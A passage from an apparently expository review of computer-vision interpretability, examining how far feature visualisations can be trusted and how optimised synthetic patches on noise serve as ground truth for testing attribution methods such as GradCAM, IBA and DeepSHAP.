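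Any unfamiliar kind of image might produce low scores, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with two other collections of photographs, a newer set showing the ImageNet classes and a set showing only objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from either collection still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result.

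However, the measure compares activations position by position, so if an ear detector is active at the top left for one image and at the bottom right for another, that counts as a difference. Photographs of the same class also differ from each other in layout, but probably less than they differ from an image that repeats the object all over the frame. Some of the low similarity may therefore come from where the features appear rather than which features are present.

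A high score wouldn't prove that a visualisation is right, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs of cows in fields, in which one unit detects grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test and still mislead people about what the unit detects.

In a related check in 2025, Görgün and colleagues took ResNet50's activations just before the output layer for images of five dog breeds and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. Photographs formed five separate clusters, while the Fourier images for all five breeds fell on a single point away from every photograph. Such maps distort distances, but the result is consistent with the low share of Fourier images that ResNet50 assigned to the intended class. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters, as expected of a method that matches the activations of photographs.

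### What a maximum can guarantee

A better search might produce images that the network processes normally, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what even a perfect visualisation could guarantee. They assume that it provides the inputs at which a unit's activation is lowest and highest, along with the activations at those two inputs. A person then predicts the activation for every other input, using any rule. Always predicting the midpoint of the two known activations gives an error of at most half the range, so a useful visualisation should make it possible to guarantee a smaller error.

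For most kinds of unit it doesn't. Consider two units with one input between 0 and 1:

f₁(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1.8x − 1.6 max(0, x − 0.5)

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. At x = 0.5, however, the first has an activation of 0.1 and the second 0.9. Any rule that predicts the activation at 0.5 from only the lowest and highest activations and the inputs that produce them must make the same prediction for both units, so it will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. The rule also can't determine whether the activation at 0.5 is closer to the highest or the lowest. The proof uses completely flat sections instead of shallow slopes, which raises the unavoidable error to 0.5, half the range.

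Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help, because a very small network can compute either function. Assuming that the function is piecewise linear and never decreases doesn't help either, because both functions have these properties. The table shows what Geirhos and colleagues proved under different assumptions.

| What is known about the unit | What the four facts guarantee about other inputs |
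|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is the best possible fit to some set of training data | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is piecewise linear, or it only ever rises or only ever falls | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | The error can still be a quarter of the range |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate, L | A useful prediction only if L is small |
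| It is linear, with several inputs | Sometimes an exact prediction, sometimes nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | An exact prediction |

A known rate of change, L, gives a lower bound on the activation near the maximum:

f(x) ≥ f(x_max) − L · (distance from x to x_max)

If the highest activation is 1 and L is 2, an input at a distance of 0.1 from the visualisation must have an activation of at least 0.8. At a distance of 0.5 the bound is 0, which is uninformative if activations can't be negative. Activations in deep networks can change very quickly as the input changes, so the bound may be informative only for images almost identical to the visualisation.

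Even two different linear units can have the same best and worst inputs, with the same activations at each. Suppose two units each take two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and their activations are 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9. Both are lowest at (0, 1), where they are 0, and highest at (1, 0), where they are 1, but at (1, 1) the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. Because the pixels are bounded, the search pushes each one to a limit and reveals only whether its weight is positive or negative. If the search fixes the length of the input instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best input is proportional to the weights, and the highest and lowest activations give the scale of the weights and the bias. In this case a regulariser determines whether anyone can recover the unit, as well as making the image readable.

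The theory applies to photographs as well, so it gives no reason to prefer dataset search. Two functions can agree on the ten photographs that activate a unit most and differ everywhere else. Anyone who generalises from a few strong examples, whether photographs or synthesised images, is assuming something about the unit that the examples don't establish.

### Do trained units behave this badly?

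These are worst-case results, and ordinary training may rarely produce the functions that cause misleading images. The table's row on training data doesn't settle this, because the proof uses a dataset made up to suit each function. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training on real photographs produces them.

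People's above-chance predictions in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues suggest that the visualisations of many trained units are informative, even though the theory shows that this can't be guaranteed. Geirhos and colleagues consider the two results consistent. For every unit whose behaviour a person predicts correctly, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation whose behaviour that person would get wrong, but this second unit may not exist in any trained network. Experiments therefore have to determine how often the images mislead in practice.

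One such experiment is to visualise something whose preferences are already known. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, did this with a model that predicts fMRI responses in the human brain from the activations of a video network. They synthesised images for seven brain regions, running five searches for each with the same settings and no image generator. All five searches for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, produced eyes, noses or other parts of faces. The images for the early visual areas contained small oriented edges, and those for later areas contained larger, more organised shapes.

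The images for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, were less informative. They contained parallel lines, and someone who didn't know the region's role would be unlikely to guess it from them. The image for V3, an early visual area, produced a higher predicted response in neighbouring V4 than in V3. The images were judged by eye, and Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face their method had produced, which makes the results look slightly better than they were.

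The best synthesised face image had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. As in the spike example, the search went well beyond the predicted response to at least that photograph, but here the image still indicated the right kind of object. The fourfold difference doesn't mean that the region would respond four times as strongly to a real image that looks more like a face.

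A single strong example leaves out much about a unit. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studied 12 class units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, starting from ten photographs that strongly activated each one. It found images fairly close to each photograph that silenced the unit, and very different images that activated it just as much. The strength of a maximum also doesn't show how often a unit is active. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* examined a diffusion model and found that one latent's strongest visualisation came from a denoising stage at which the latent was active less often than at another stage.

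#### Would simpler units help?

Since the theory allows guarantees for sufficiently simple units, researchers could try to build networks with such units. To see whether simpler units are easier to predict, Geirhos and colleagues studied 84 InceptionV1 units whose responses people had already tried to predict. Starting from photographs, they ran a search for each unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. A linear unit's gradient wouldn't change direction at all. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps (r = −0.36). The correlation was weaker over the whole search, and a second measure, the distance of the search from a straight line, didn't correlate with people's accuracy (r = 0.02). The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

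Adversarial training also limits how quickly a network's output can change, but in practice it doesn't guarantee faithful visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues applied their second construction to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and again made a whole layer's visualisations nearly identical. Accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%. They had to adjust the method because the activations of photographs and synthesised images were closer together than in an ordinary network, and a photograph activated some units more strongly than a synthesised image did.

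### Testing the image as a hypothesis

Researchers can use a visualisation without a guarantee that it is reliable if they treat it as a hypothesis and test it in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore but not to confirm. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier example of such testing. It examined ten units in one layer of InceptionV1 whose visualisations show curves at different angles. The visualisations still showed curves when a diversity term rewarded different kinds of image.

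The most detailed tests were on a unit called 3b:379, starting with images sampled at every level of activation, including the negative values that the network later sets to zero. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualisation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Straight lines gave values near zero, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle gave the most negative values. This test addresses the problem in the spike example because it measures the unit's behaviour on natural inputs instead of inferring it from the maximum.

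Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of the images by hand without seeing their activations. The labels mostly matched the activations, but many images that activated the unit had no obvious curve. Because strong activations are rare, the team also estimated how much of the unit's total output came from each kind of image. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output.

They blame the rest mainly on labelling errors and noisy images, because attribution revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. That may be right, but they displayed those attributions using feature visualisation. It is a little circular to use the method to explain away results that don't fit a hypothesis drawn from it.

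Drawing the test images avoids this problem, because nobody has to label them. The team drew curves of varying angle and curvature, and those that best matched the visualisation raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference. The team also tested whether the unit simply responds to any shape with edges in the right orientation, by drawing two straight lines that meet at a corner. These lines activated the unit too, but the activation rose as the team rounded the corner into a curve.

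The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which the visualisation had not revealed. "Responds to curves at this angle" therefore describes the unit's general behaviour well, but not precisely. The visualisations also contained small lines perpendicular to the curve, which the team could not fully explain.

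Photographs can also correct a first interpretation of a synthesised image. Unit 4a:406, in a later layer, appeared to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing responses at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) later tested curve detectors in another way. It worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then built curve detectors by hand on the same principles. The hand-built detectors' responses to drawn curves were close to those of the originals over a range of sizes and angles. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used drawn patterns to study units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. These units often respond at the edge of an object, but they also respond to such a change in detail where there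 is no edge.

This kind of testing is slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them. Curves are unusually convenient to test, because a researcher can draw one with any angle and curvature. Varying one property at a time in a drawing of a dog's face is much harder.

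## Generating features with a known effect to test attribution methods

The drawn curves made good test images because the team knew exactly what each one contained. Khakzar and colleagues optimise patches on a background of noise. They know how each patch affects the network's output, so the patches are useful for testing attribution methods.

Another way to get ground truth is to train a network on a synthetic dataset after choosing what determines the labels, as in CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes. This gives only partial control, because the network may learn to rely on some other regularity in the scenes. With optimised patches, the experimenter doesn't have to assume what the network learned, because they can add or remove each patch and measure the change in the output.

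Some attribution methods come with proofs that they satisfy axioms, which are properties that any reasonable division of credit should have. Khakzar and colleagues argue that these methods still need to be tested experimentally, because a proof may omit a condition and the code often only approximates the method in the proof.

### The nine methods

Khakzar and colleagues tested nine attribution methods. The first four in the table work by backpropagation, the next three mainly use the activations or gradients of internal layers, and the last two remove information and observe the effect.

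| Method | How it scores the parts of an image |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the class score to each pixel, as in the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues |
| Guided Backpropagation | The same backward pass with a modified gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient on a path from a baseline image to the actual one, multiplied by the difference between the two |
| DeepSHAP | An approximation to the Shapley value, a division of credit from game theory, by a modified backward pass |
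| GradCAM | A late layer's channels, weighted by their gradients and added up into one coarse map |
| GradCAM++ | As GradCAM, with a different weighting rule, and usable at earlier layers |
| FullGrad | A combination of gradients and biases from every layer |
| IBA | Replaces internal activations with noise, keeping the smallest region that preserves the predictive information |
| Extremal Perturbation | Searches for the smallest region of the image that preserves the prediction |

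A contribution is always relative to some alternative, which here is the reference input. Removing a patch means putting the noise back.

### Making a patch

A patch is a group of pixels with particular values. Let Φ_a(f) stand for the score of class a when the reference input contains patch f, and Φ_a(∅) for the score of the reference alone. To make a patch that raises the score as much as possible, the search minimises

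L_a(f) = −Φ_a(f)

To make a patch that produces a chosen score c, the search minimises the cross-entropy between the score and c, changing only the patch's pixels. If adding the patch changes the score, the patch must have contributed to it. This is the sensitivity axiom, and it supplies the ground truth for patches that have an effect.

Optimising the patch's pixels directly often left the search stuck in a poor solution. Khakzar and colleagues therefore used a deep image prior, which optimises the weights of an untrained network that outputs the patch. The patches also tend to resemble the target class, which makes the experiments more intuitive.

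They also draw on adversarial patches, which Brown, Mané and colleagues described in 2017. An adversarial patch is a small image optimised to make a network give a wrong answer when someone places it in a scene, for example as a printed sticker or poster. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports that such patches reliably fool classifiers and object detectors in both physical and digital settings. An attacker wants the patch to override everything else in the picture, but a patch that has no effect on the class in question is equally useful for testing attribution.

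The position of a patch can change its effect. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* tested ten existing patches on all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, at three sizes and at every second pixel position. It found that networks were consistently especially vulnerable to patches in certain positions. Khakzar and colleagues moved their patches during optimisation so that the results wouldn't depend on one location.

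### A patch with no effect on the class

A null feature for class a is one that leaves the score of class a unchanged in every combination with the other features:

Φ_a(S and f) = Φ_a(S) for every set S of other features

With n features there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets. Two patches give just two conditions, but ten patches would give 512.

A patch of ordinary noise would already be null, but it would be a poor test, since few methods would single it out. The null patch therefore has to strongly activate some other class, b. Khakzar and colleagues optimise two patches at the same time. The first, f_a, minimises L_a(f_a), and the second, f_null, minimises

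L_b(f_null) + [Φ_a(f_a, f_null) − Φ_a(f_a)]² + [Φ_a(f_null) − Φ_a(∅)]²

The first term makes f_null activate class b. The second penalises any change f_null makes to the score of class a when f_a is present, and the third penalises any such change when f_a is absent. Here is an example with made-up scores.

| Patches in the image | Score for class a |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| f_a | 8.0 |
| f_null | 0.3 |
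| Both | 7.9 |

The penalty is (7.9 − 8.0)² + (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The search would continue to lower it while keeping class b active.

Balancing the terms was difficult. Khakzar and colleagues first optimised the patches only to activate their own classes, then multiplied each penalty by a weight that depends on the relative size of the violation:

κ = tanh( |difference between the two scores| / smaller of the two scores in absolute value )

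In the example, the violation with f_a present is 0.1 on a score of 7.9, so κ is about 0.01. Without f_a, the violation is 0.2 on a score of 0.1, so κ is about 0.96. To keep the weights from changing abruptly, each one starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards its current κ at each step. After one step, the two weights would be about 0.45 and 0.55.

The search stops when the effect of removing the patches is within a threshold of the intended effect, so a "null" patch is only approximately null. Over 1,000 generated images, the leftover change averaged 7.1% of the output for the null, double-feature and saturation tests, and 6.5% for the single-feature test.

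The null score is the share of the total attribution for class a that falls on the null patch:

(sum of S_a over f_null) / (sum of S_a over the whole map)

where S_a is the attribution map for class a. If a map distributes 100 points of importance and puts 30 on f_null, the score is 0.30, and lower is better. The published formula has f_a in the numerator, as does the preprint's, but this must be a misprint. The accompanying text defines the score by the contributions assigned to the null feature, and with f_a in the numerator a good method would get a high score.

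### Explaining two different classes

If different parts of an image drive two class scores, the explanations of those scores should differ too. Khakzar and colleagues call this class sensitivity and test it in two ways.

The single-feature test uses one patch, which activates class a but is null for class b. It minimises

L_a(f_a) + [Φ_b(f_a) − Φ_b(∅)]²

The attribution map for class a should highlight the patch, and the map for class b should not. For each map, the metric divides the average attribution inside the patch by the average outside it. It then correlates the ratios for class a with those for class b across the generated images. A high correlation is supposed to mean that the method highlights the same patch for both classes.

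This metric is rather indirect. If the ratios for class a in three images were 10, 20 and 30, and those for class b were 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be 1, even though the method gave the patch a tenth of the relative importance for class b. A low correlation also doesn't show that the patch gets little importance for class b. The scores are easier to trust when the maps show the same thing.

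The double-feature test uses a patch for each class. Patch f_a minimises

L_a(f_a) + [Φ_b(f_a, f_b) − Φ_b(f_b)]²

and f_b minimises the same expression with a and b exchanged. Removing f_a must not affect class b while f_b is present, and vice versa. This is less strict than the null condition, because it allows f_a to raise the score for class b when f_b is absent. Khakzar and colleagues accordingly describe each patch as the dominant contributor to its own class and don't claim that it is the only one.

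The metric for this test compares the two maps pixel by pixel and adds up the smaller of the two values over both patches:

(sum of min(S_a, S_b) over f_a and f_b) / (sum of S_a over f_a + sum of S_b over f_b)

For example, the map for class a might put 80 points on f_a and 10 on f_b, while the map for class b puts 20 on f_a and 70 on f_b. If each map spreads its points evenly within a patch, the score is (20 + 10)/(80 + 70) = 0.2. Two identical maps would score 1, and two maps that each covered only the correct patch would score 0.

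### Two patches that each suffice

An obvious way to measure a feature's importance is to remove it and see how far the score falls. This breaks down when the image contains a spare. Khakzar and colleagues build such a case from two patches, f₁ and f₂, that each produce the score c alone and still produce c together. Patch f₁ minimises

L_a(f₁) + [Φ_a(f₁, f₂) − Φ_a(f₂)]²

and f₂ minimises the same expression with the two patches exchanged. Here L_a is the version of the loss that aims for the value c.

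Removing either patch leaves the score at c, so leave-one-out removal gives both an importance of zero. Yet together they account for the whole score. The Shapley value avoids this result. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each raises the score when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. With two patches there are only two orders, so the value of the first is

½[Φ_a(f₁) − Φ_a(∅)] + ½[Φ_a(f₁, f₂) − Φ_a(f₂)]

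If the reference scores 0, this is ½c + ½(c − c) = c/2. The second patch also gets c/2, and the two values add up to the full score.

The same formula gives the contribution of the imperfect null patch in the earlier example. Its Shapley value for class a is ½(0.3 − 0.1) + ½(7.9 − 8.0) = 0.05, which equals the penalty only by coincidence. The value for f_a is 7.75. The null patch therefore receives less than 1% of the credit, so its small leftover effect could not justify a null score of 0.30.

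Gradient methods also differ from each other when features saturate. Let s₁ and s₂ measure how fully each patch is present, from 0 to 1, and let the score be c × min(1, s₁ + s₂). When both patches are fully present, slightly weakening either one doesn't change the score, so the plain gradient is zero, as is the leave-one-out attribution. Integrated Gradients increases both patches together from 0. The gradient with respect to each patch is c until both are half present, and 0 after that. Its average along this path is c/2, which here equals each patch's Shapley value.

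The saturation metric is the correlation, across images, between the attribution on f₁ and the attribution on f₂. Khakzar and colleagues expect a method that picks only one patch to have a lower correlation, so they treat a higher correlation as better. But a method can divide the importance almost equally and still get the lowest possible score. If a method split 100 points between the patches 55–45, 50–50 and 45–55 in three images, the correlation would be −1, because any increase on one patch would mean an equal decrease on the other.

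### Results

Khakzar and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet. In their layer-by-layer tests, they identify it only as a ResNet. For the null test, they generated 1,000 images, choosing the class for each at random. Lower values are better in every column except the last.

| Method | Null feature | Two classes, one patch | Two classes, two patches | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
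| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 | 0.469 | −0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.931 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

The null scores for FullGrad and DeepSHAP don't fit the stated definition very well. If all attributions are positive, a share can't exceed 1, and a share of 1.00 would mean that FullGrad gave the null patch everything and f_a nothing. But Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the worst methods identify every feature as important. Dividing the attribution on the null patch by the attribution on f_a would explain both figures, because a method that treated the patches alike would then score 1. Negative attributions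 could also produce a share above 1. The ranking would probably be much the same either way, but a score of 0.45, for example, may not mean 45% of the total.

Six of the nine methods clearly fail the null test: DeepSHAP, FullGrad, Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM++. Removing a patch that should have no effect did change the output, but only by about 7% on average, which doesn't seem large enough to explain these failures. GradCAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation do much better. Some of GradCAM's remaining error may come from its coarse map, which can extend past the edge of a patch.

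DeepSHAP's failure is the most surprising, because the exact Shapley value of a null feature is always zero. Khakzar and colleagues blame the backward pass that DeepSHAP uses to approximate the value, since the other methods that rely on gradients also fail. DeepSHAP's failure supports their argument for testing a method's code as well as its theory.

The same three methods do best when the image has a patch for each class. FullGrad produces nearly the same map for each class. The remaining backpropagation methods shift only part of their attribution to the other patch when the class being explained changes.

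With just one patch in the image, GradCAM is the only method that clearly passes. IBA scores moderately well, although Khakzar and colleagues report that it can still highlight the patch for the wrong class. Extremal Perturbation scored best in the two-patch test but scores poorly here. The paper suggests that removal methods may highlight the only predictive feature in the image even if it predicts a different class. The patch should barely affect the class being explained, but the surrounding noise may not affect that class much either, so the patch's small remaining effect could still be the largest.

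#### Which methods share the credit?

Khakzar and colleagues expected Extremal Perturbation to do badly on saturation because it looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. When either patch alone is enough, that region leaves the other out. Their example images show that both Extremal Perturbation and IBA can highlight just one patch.

The correlations alone would be weak evidence for this. GradCAM++ has the second-lowest correlation, −0.571, but they don't list it among the methods that favour one patch. Guided Backpropagation has the highest correlation by far, but it also highlights null patches and produces similar maps for different classes. As they point out, a method that highlights everything will also highlight both sufficient patches, which doesn't show that it divides credit fairly. GradCAM's correlation of 0.243 is easier to interpret as shared credit, since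 GradCAM mostly avoids highlighting null patches.

#### Earlier layers

GradCAM++ and IBA can also explain a network using its earlier layers, which have higher resolution. Khakzar and colleagues repeated three tests at four depths of the ResNet, where layer 4 is the deepest.

| Method and test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++, null feature | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
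| GradCAM++, two patches | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| GradCAM++, one patch | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |
| IBA, null feature | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| IBA, two patches | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| IBA, one patch | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |

They conclude that both methods satisfy the axioms only at the final layer. This is, if anything, generous to GradCAM++, whose scores at layer 4 are still poor. But it is too restrictive for IBA, which does slightly better at layer 3 than at layer 4 on the null test and clearly better on the single-feature test. Even at layer 1, IBA beats every GradCAM++ score in the table.

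A more general limitation is that the metrics add up attribution over whole patches, so a blurry map can still score well if most of its attribution falls on the right patch. This favours GradCAM. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests GradCAM and related methods on synthetic images that include some very small shapes, chosen to challenge coarse maps. That kind of test would be more informative for a user who needs to know which edge or stripe mattered.

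All these results also come from patches on noise. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that when a test removes pixels, the score may change because the altered image is unlike the training data, and a similar concern applies here. But Khakzar and colleagues argue that an attribution method should identify contributions correctly for any input, even an unnatural one.

### A visible dog that changes nothing

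Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already optimised patches with no effect, but they put them on photographs. Their search adds a change δ to a photograph x and minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ − 0.01‖δ‖ + R

where f(x) is the list of scores for all the classes and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers. The first term keeps every score almost the same. The second rewards a large change, because otherwise the search could simply leave the photograph alone. R keeps the pixels within their permitted range and discourages changes outside a chosen region.

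The search starts from a picture of a dog pasted into a scene and alters its pixels only slightly, so the result still looks like a dog. In one example, adding the dog changed the scores by 0.2, which is less than 1% of the score vector's magnitude of 31.9. An attribution map that highlights the dog would mislead a user into thinking that it mattered to the output.

Yang and Kim compare the average attribution in the dog's region before and after they add the dog. The input independence rate is the percentage of images in which this average changes by less than 10%. For example, a method passes for an image if the average rises from 0.20 to 0.21 (a 5% change), but fails if it rises to 0.30 (a 50% change). They chose the 10% threshold by eye, because the difference became visible in some maps at roughly that point.

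The tests covered GradCAM, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image) and gradient times input, along with some combinations. The network was a ResNet50 fine-tuned on scenes, and the rates come from ten trials of 100 pairs of images. For over 80% of the images, most methods assigned much more importance to the region when the dog was there. GradCAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions.

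GradCAM therefore does well in both sets of experiments, but the plain gradient passes this test and fails the null test. This can happen with a unit that has four inputs and outputs x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄. Setting the first two inputs to 5 adds 10 to the output. Setting the last two to 5 adds nothing, whatever the first two are, so those two inputs form a null patch.

The size of the gradient is 1 for all four inputs. Adding the null patch doesn't change its gradient, so the method passes the test used by Yang and Kim. But the null patch gets as much importance as the patch that produces the whole effect, so the method fails the null test. Even a map that gave every pixel of every image the same importance would have a perfect input independence rate.

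Gradient times input gives the null patch scores of 0 and 0 before the patch is added, and 5 and −5 afterwards. The scores of 5 and −5 sum to 0, which is correct for the patch as a whole. But Yang and Kim kept only the positive attributions, which would leave the 5 and make the patch look important. Some of the failures may therefore come from how people display attributions as well as from the methods themselves. The failures still matter to users, because discarding negative values is common.

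The two kinds of patch also meet different requirements. The dog must leave all the class scores nearly unchanged, but only when added to one complete photograph, so a dog that has no effect in a bedroom might have one if the bed were removed. The requirement for the null patch from Khakzar and colleagues covers just one class score, which must stay unchanged whether or not the other patch is present.

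Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails their easy benchmark will probably fail harder tests, but that passing doesn't guarantee correct attributions on real photographs. GradCAM's good results on noise don't guarantee them either.

### Locating a change that alters the prediction

Optimised changes to an input can also test whether an attribution method finds the part that affected the output. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) divided photographs into segments and ran adversarial attacks that could each alter only the pixels in one of the largest segments. One attack made a network classify a flower as a "wolf spider". The attacks produced 608 images in which the location of the change was known, and the paper tested whether attributions for the wrong class highlighted the altered segment.

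LIME, which estimates the importance of segments by hiding some of them and observing the output, located the changes better than gradient saliency or Guided Backpropagation, even though the attacks used gradients. LIME may have had an advantage because it works with segments and each attack covered one. The unaltered part of a photograph may also contribute to the wrong class, so attributing importance to areas outside the attacked segment isn't necessarily an error. Patches on noise mostly avoid this problem.

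### Later work with constructed inputs

Few later studies seem to have reused the patches from Khakzar and colleagues, although related ideas continue to appear. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a GAN to generate inputs for testing whether explanations are stable. They argue that earlier tests largely ignore differences in the network's output. If a small change to the image changes the output, a different explanation may be correct, and penalising the attribution method for that difference would measure a weakness of the network instead. Their new definition of similar inputs resembles Yang and Kim's requirement that class scores stay unchanged.

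An optimisation meant to find a feature can also generate one by accident. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) studies attribution by direct optimisation, which searches for a map that scores well on the insertion test. This test adds pixels back in order of importance and measures how quickly the class score rises. The unconstrained search had the best insertion scores in the study, but it induced the requested class even when the input was completely black, for 92.8–100% of targets in convolutional networks and 99.5% in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer.

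A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the search must have created the patterns that activated the network. A high insertion score for a photograph therefore doesn't show that the map located what the network originally used. This is relevant to the low null score of Extremal Perturbation, which also optimises a region, though under constraints that this search lacks.

Other recent benchmarks obtain their ground truth without optimising patches. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* pastes circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and trains a network to classify the shapes. The backgrounds don't predict the class, so the benchmark counts any importance assigned to them as a mistake. This assumes that the network has learned to ignore the backgrounds, which is reasonable if it has learned the task well. *Backdoor-based Explainable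 AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) gains more control by training networks to respond to a particular trigger. However, it tests attributions on networks whose weights were altered for the benchmark, whereas a generated patch can test them on the network that people use.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* defines the importance of an input component as the change in the prediction when that component is altered according to a fixed rule. If an input contains two patches, either of which is enough to raise the output by c, and each patch counts as a separate component, then altering one would not change the prediction, and the ground truth for both would be zero. A method that gave each patch its Shapley value, c/2, would be marked wrong. The designer of such a benchmark therefore has to choose between these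 definitions of importance before scoring any method.

An obvious next step would be to use generated features to test attribution methods on vision transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks and notes that most evidence about such methods comes from convolutional networks. It finds that methods in GradCAM's family have limited robustness on transformers whose attention covers the whole image. *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that none of the earlier methods it tested was reliable on every family of vision transformer. GradCAM's success on a ResNet is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a transformer. Both papers also find that faithfulness correlation, a popular measure that compares attributions with the effect of removing pixels, distinguishes good methods from bad poorly or not at all.

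Khakzar and colleagues' framework should work on other networks, because it requires only that the optimisation succeeds. They acknowledge that the optimisation takes time, but the generated images can be reused to test any attribution method on the same network.

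## Objections to generated features as ground truth

Khakzar later co-wrote *AttributionLab*, which raises two objections to the patch experiments. One is that patches on noise are unlike anything in the training data. The other is that nobody knows which parts of a patch contribute to the output, or how. One can also question how strictly null a null patch is, and whether the axioms are right.

### Patches on noise are unfamiliar

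A classifier trained on photographs has not been trained on patches surrounded by noise, so its internal activations may take unusual values on such images. An attribution method could therefore fail on these images and still work on photographs. It could also do well on them and fail on photographs, where features overlap and have no clear edges.

The image's unfamiliarity doesn't make the ground truth wrong, because the patch test measures the patch's effect directly on the same image the method has to explain. A deletion test instead uses a damaged photograph to infer what mattered in the intact one, so it can mislead if the damage confuses the network. It remains uncertain whether results on noise carry over to photographs.

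An argument in *AttributionLab* suggests how to read a failure. Most attribution methods claim to work for a whole class of networks F. If M(f) measures how well a method's maps match the truth for network f, the claim is that

M(f) ≥ γ for every f in F

where γ is the lowest acceptable match. One network below γ refutes the claim, while a pass on one network proves little. The same reasoning applies to images, so a failure on noise refutes the claim that a method works on any input. But few users need a claim that broad. For somebody who only explains photographs, the failure is a reason for suspicion, and Yang and Kim's test on ordinary scenes is more relevant.

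### Which pixels in the patch matter?

If one corner produces a patch's entire effect, a map that highlights only that corner scores no better than one that covers the whole patch evenly. The problem is more serious for null patches, because a patch can have no effect as a whole even though every pixel in it has one.

One network in *AttributionLab* counts the white pixels in an image and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so an image with 100 white pixels gives 10. Adding 30 white pixels never changes the output, whatever else the image contains, so a patch of 30 white pixels is an exact null feature by the definition that Khakzar and colleagues use. But adding or removing any single white pixel does change the output, and the ground truth in *AttributionLab* contradicts the null-feature label by giving each pixel in the patch full importance.

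This weakens the conclusion about DeepSHAP. Suppose the network instead outputs the remainder when the number of white pixels is divided by 2, and the image has three white pixels, one forming f_a and two forming f_null. Adding the null patch doesn't change the output, whether or not f_a is present. But the three pixels are interchangeable, so exact Shapley values for single pixels give each a third of the credit, and the null patch gets two thirds. A method that scores single pixels can therefore fail the null test even if it calculates Shapley values exactly. The null score alone doesn't show that DeepSHAP's backward pass is at fault, though Khakzar and colleagues may still be right to blame it, since an image classifier is unlikely to behave much like a remainder.

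### How null is a null patch?

The optimisation limits the null patch's effect only when the other patch is either absent or fully present. The null patch's effect in other situations may matter more than the small effect that remains in these two.

Integrated Gradients, for example, averages gradients over images in which both patches have partly faded into the baseline. Let s_a and s_n be the strengths of f_a and f_null, from 0 to 1, and let the score be

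s_a × (1 + 4s_n(1 − s_n))

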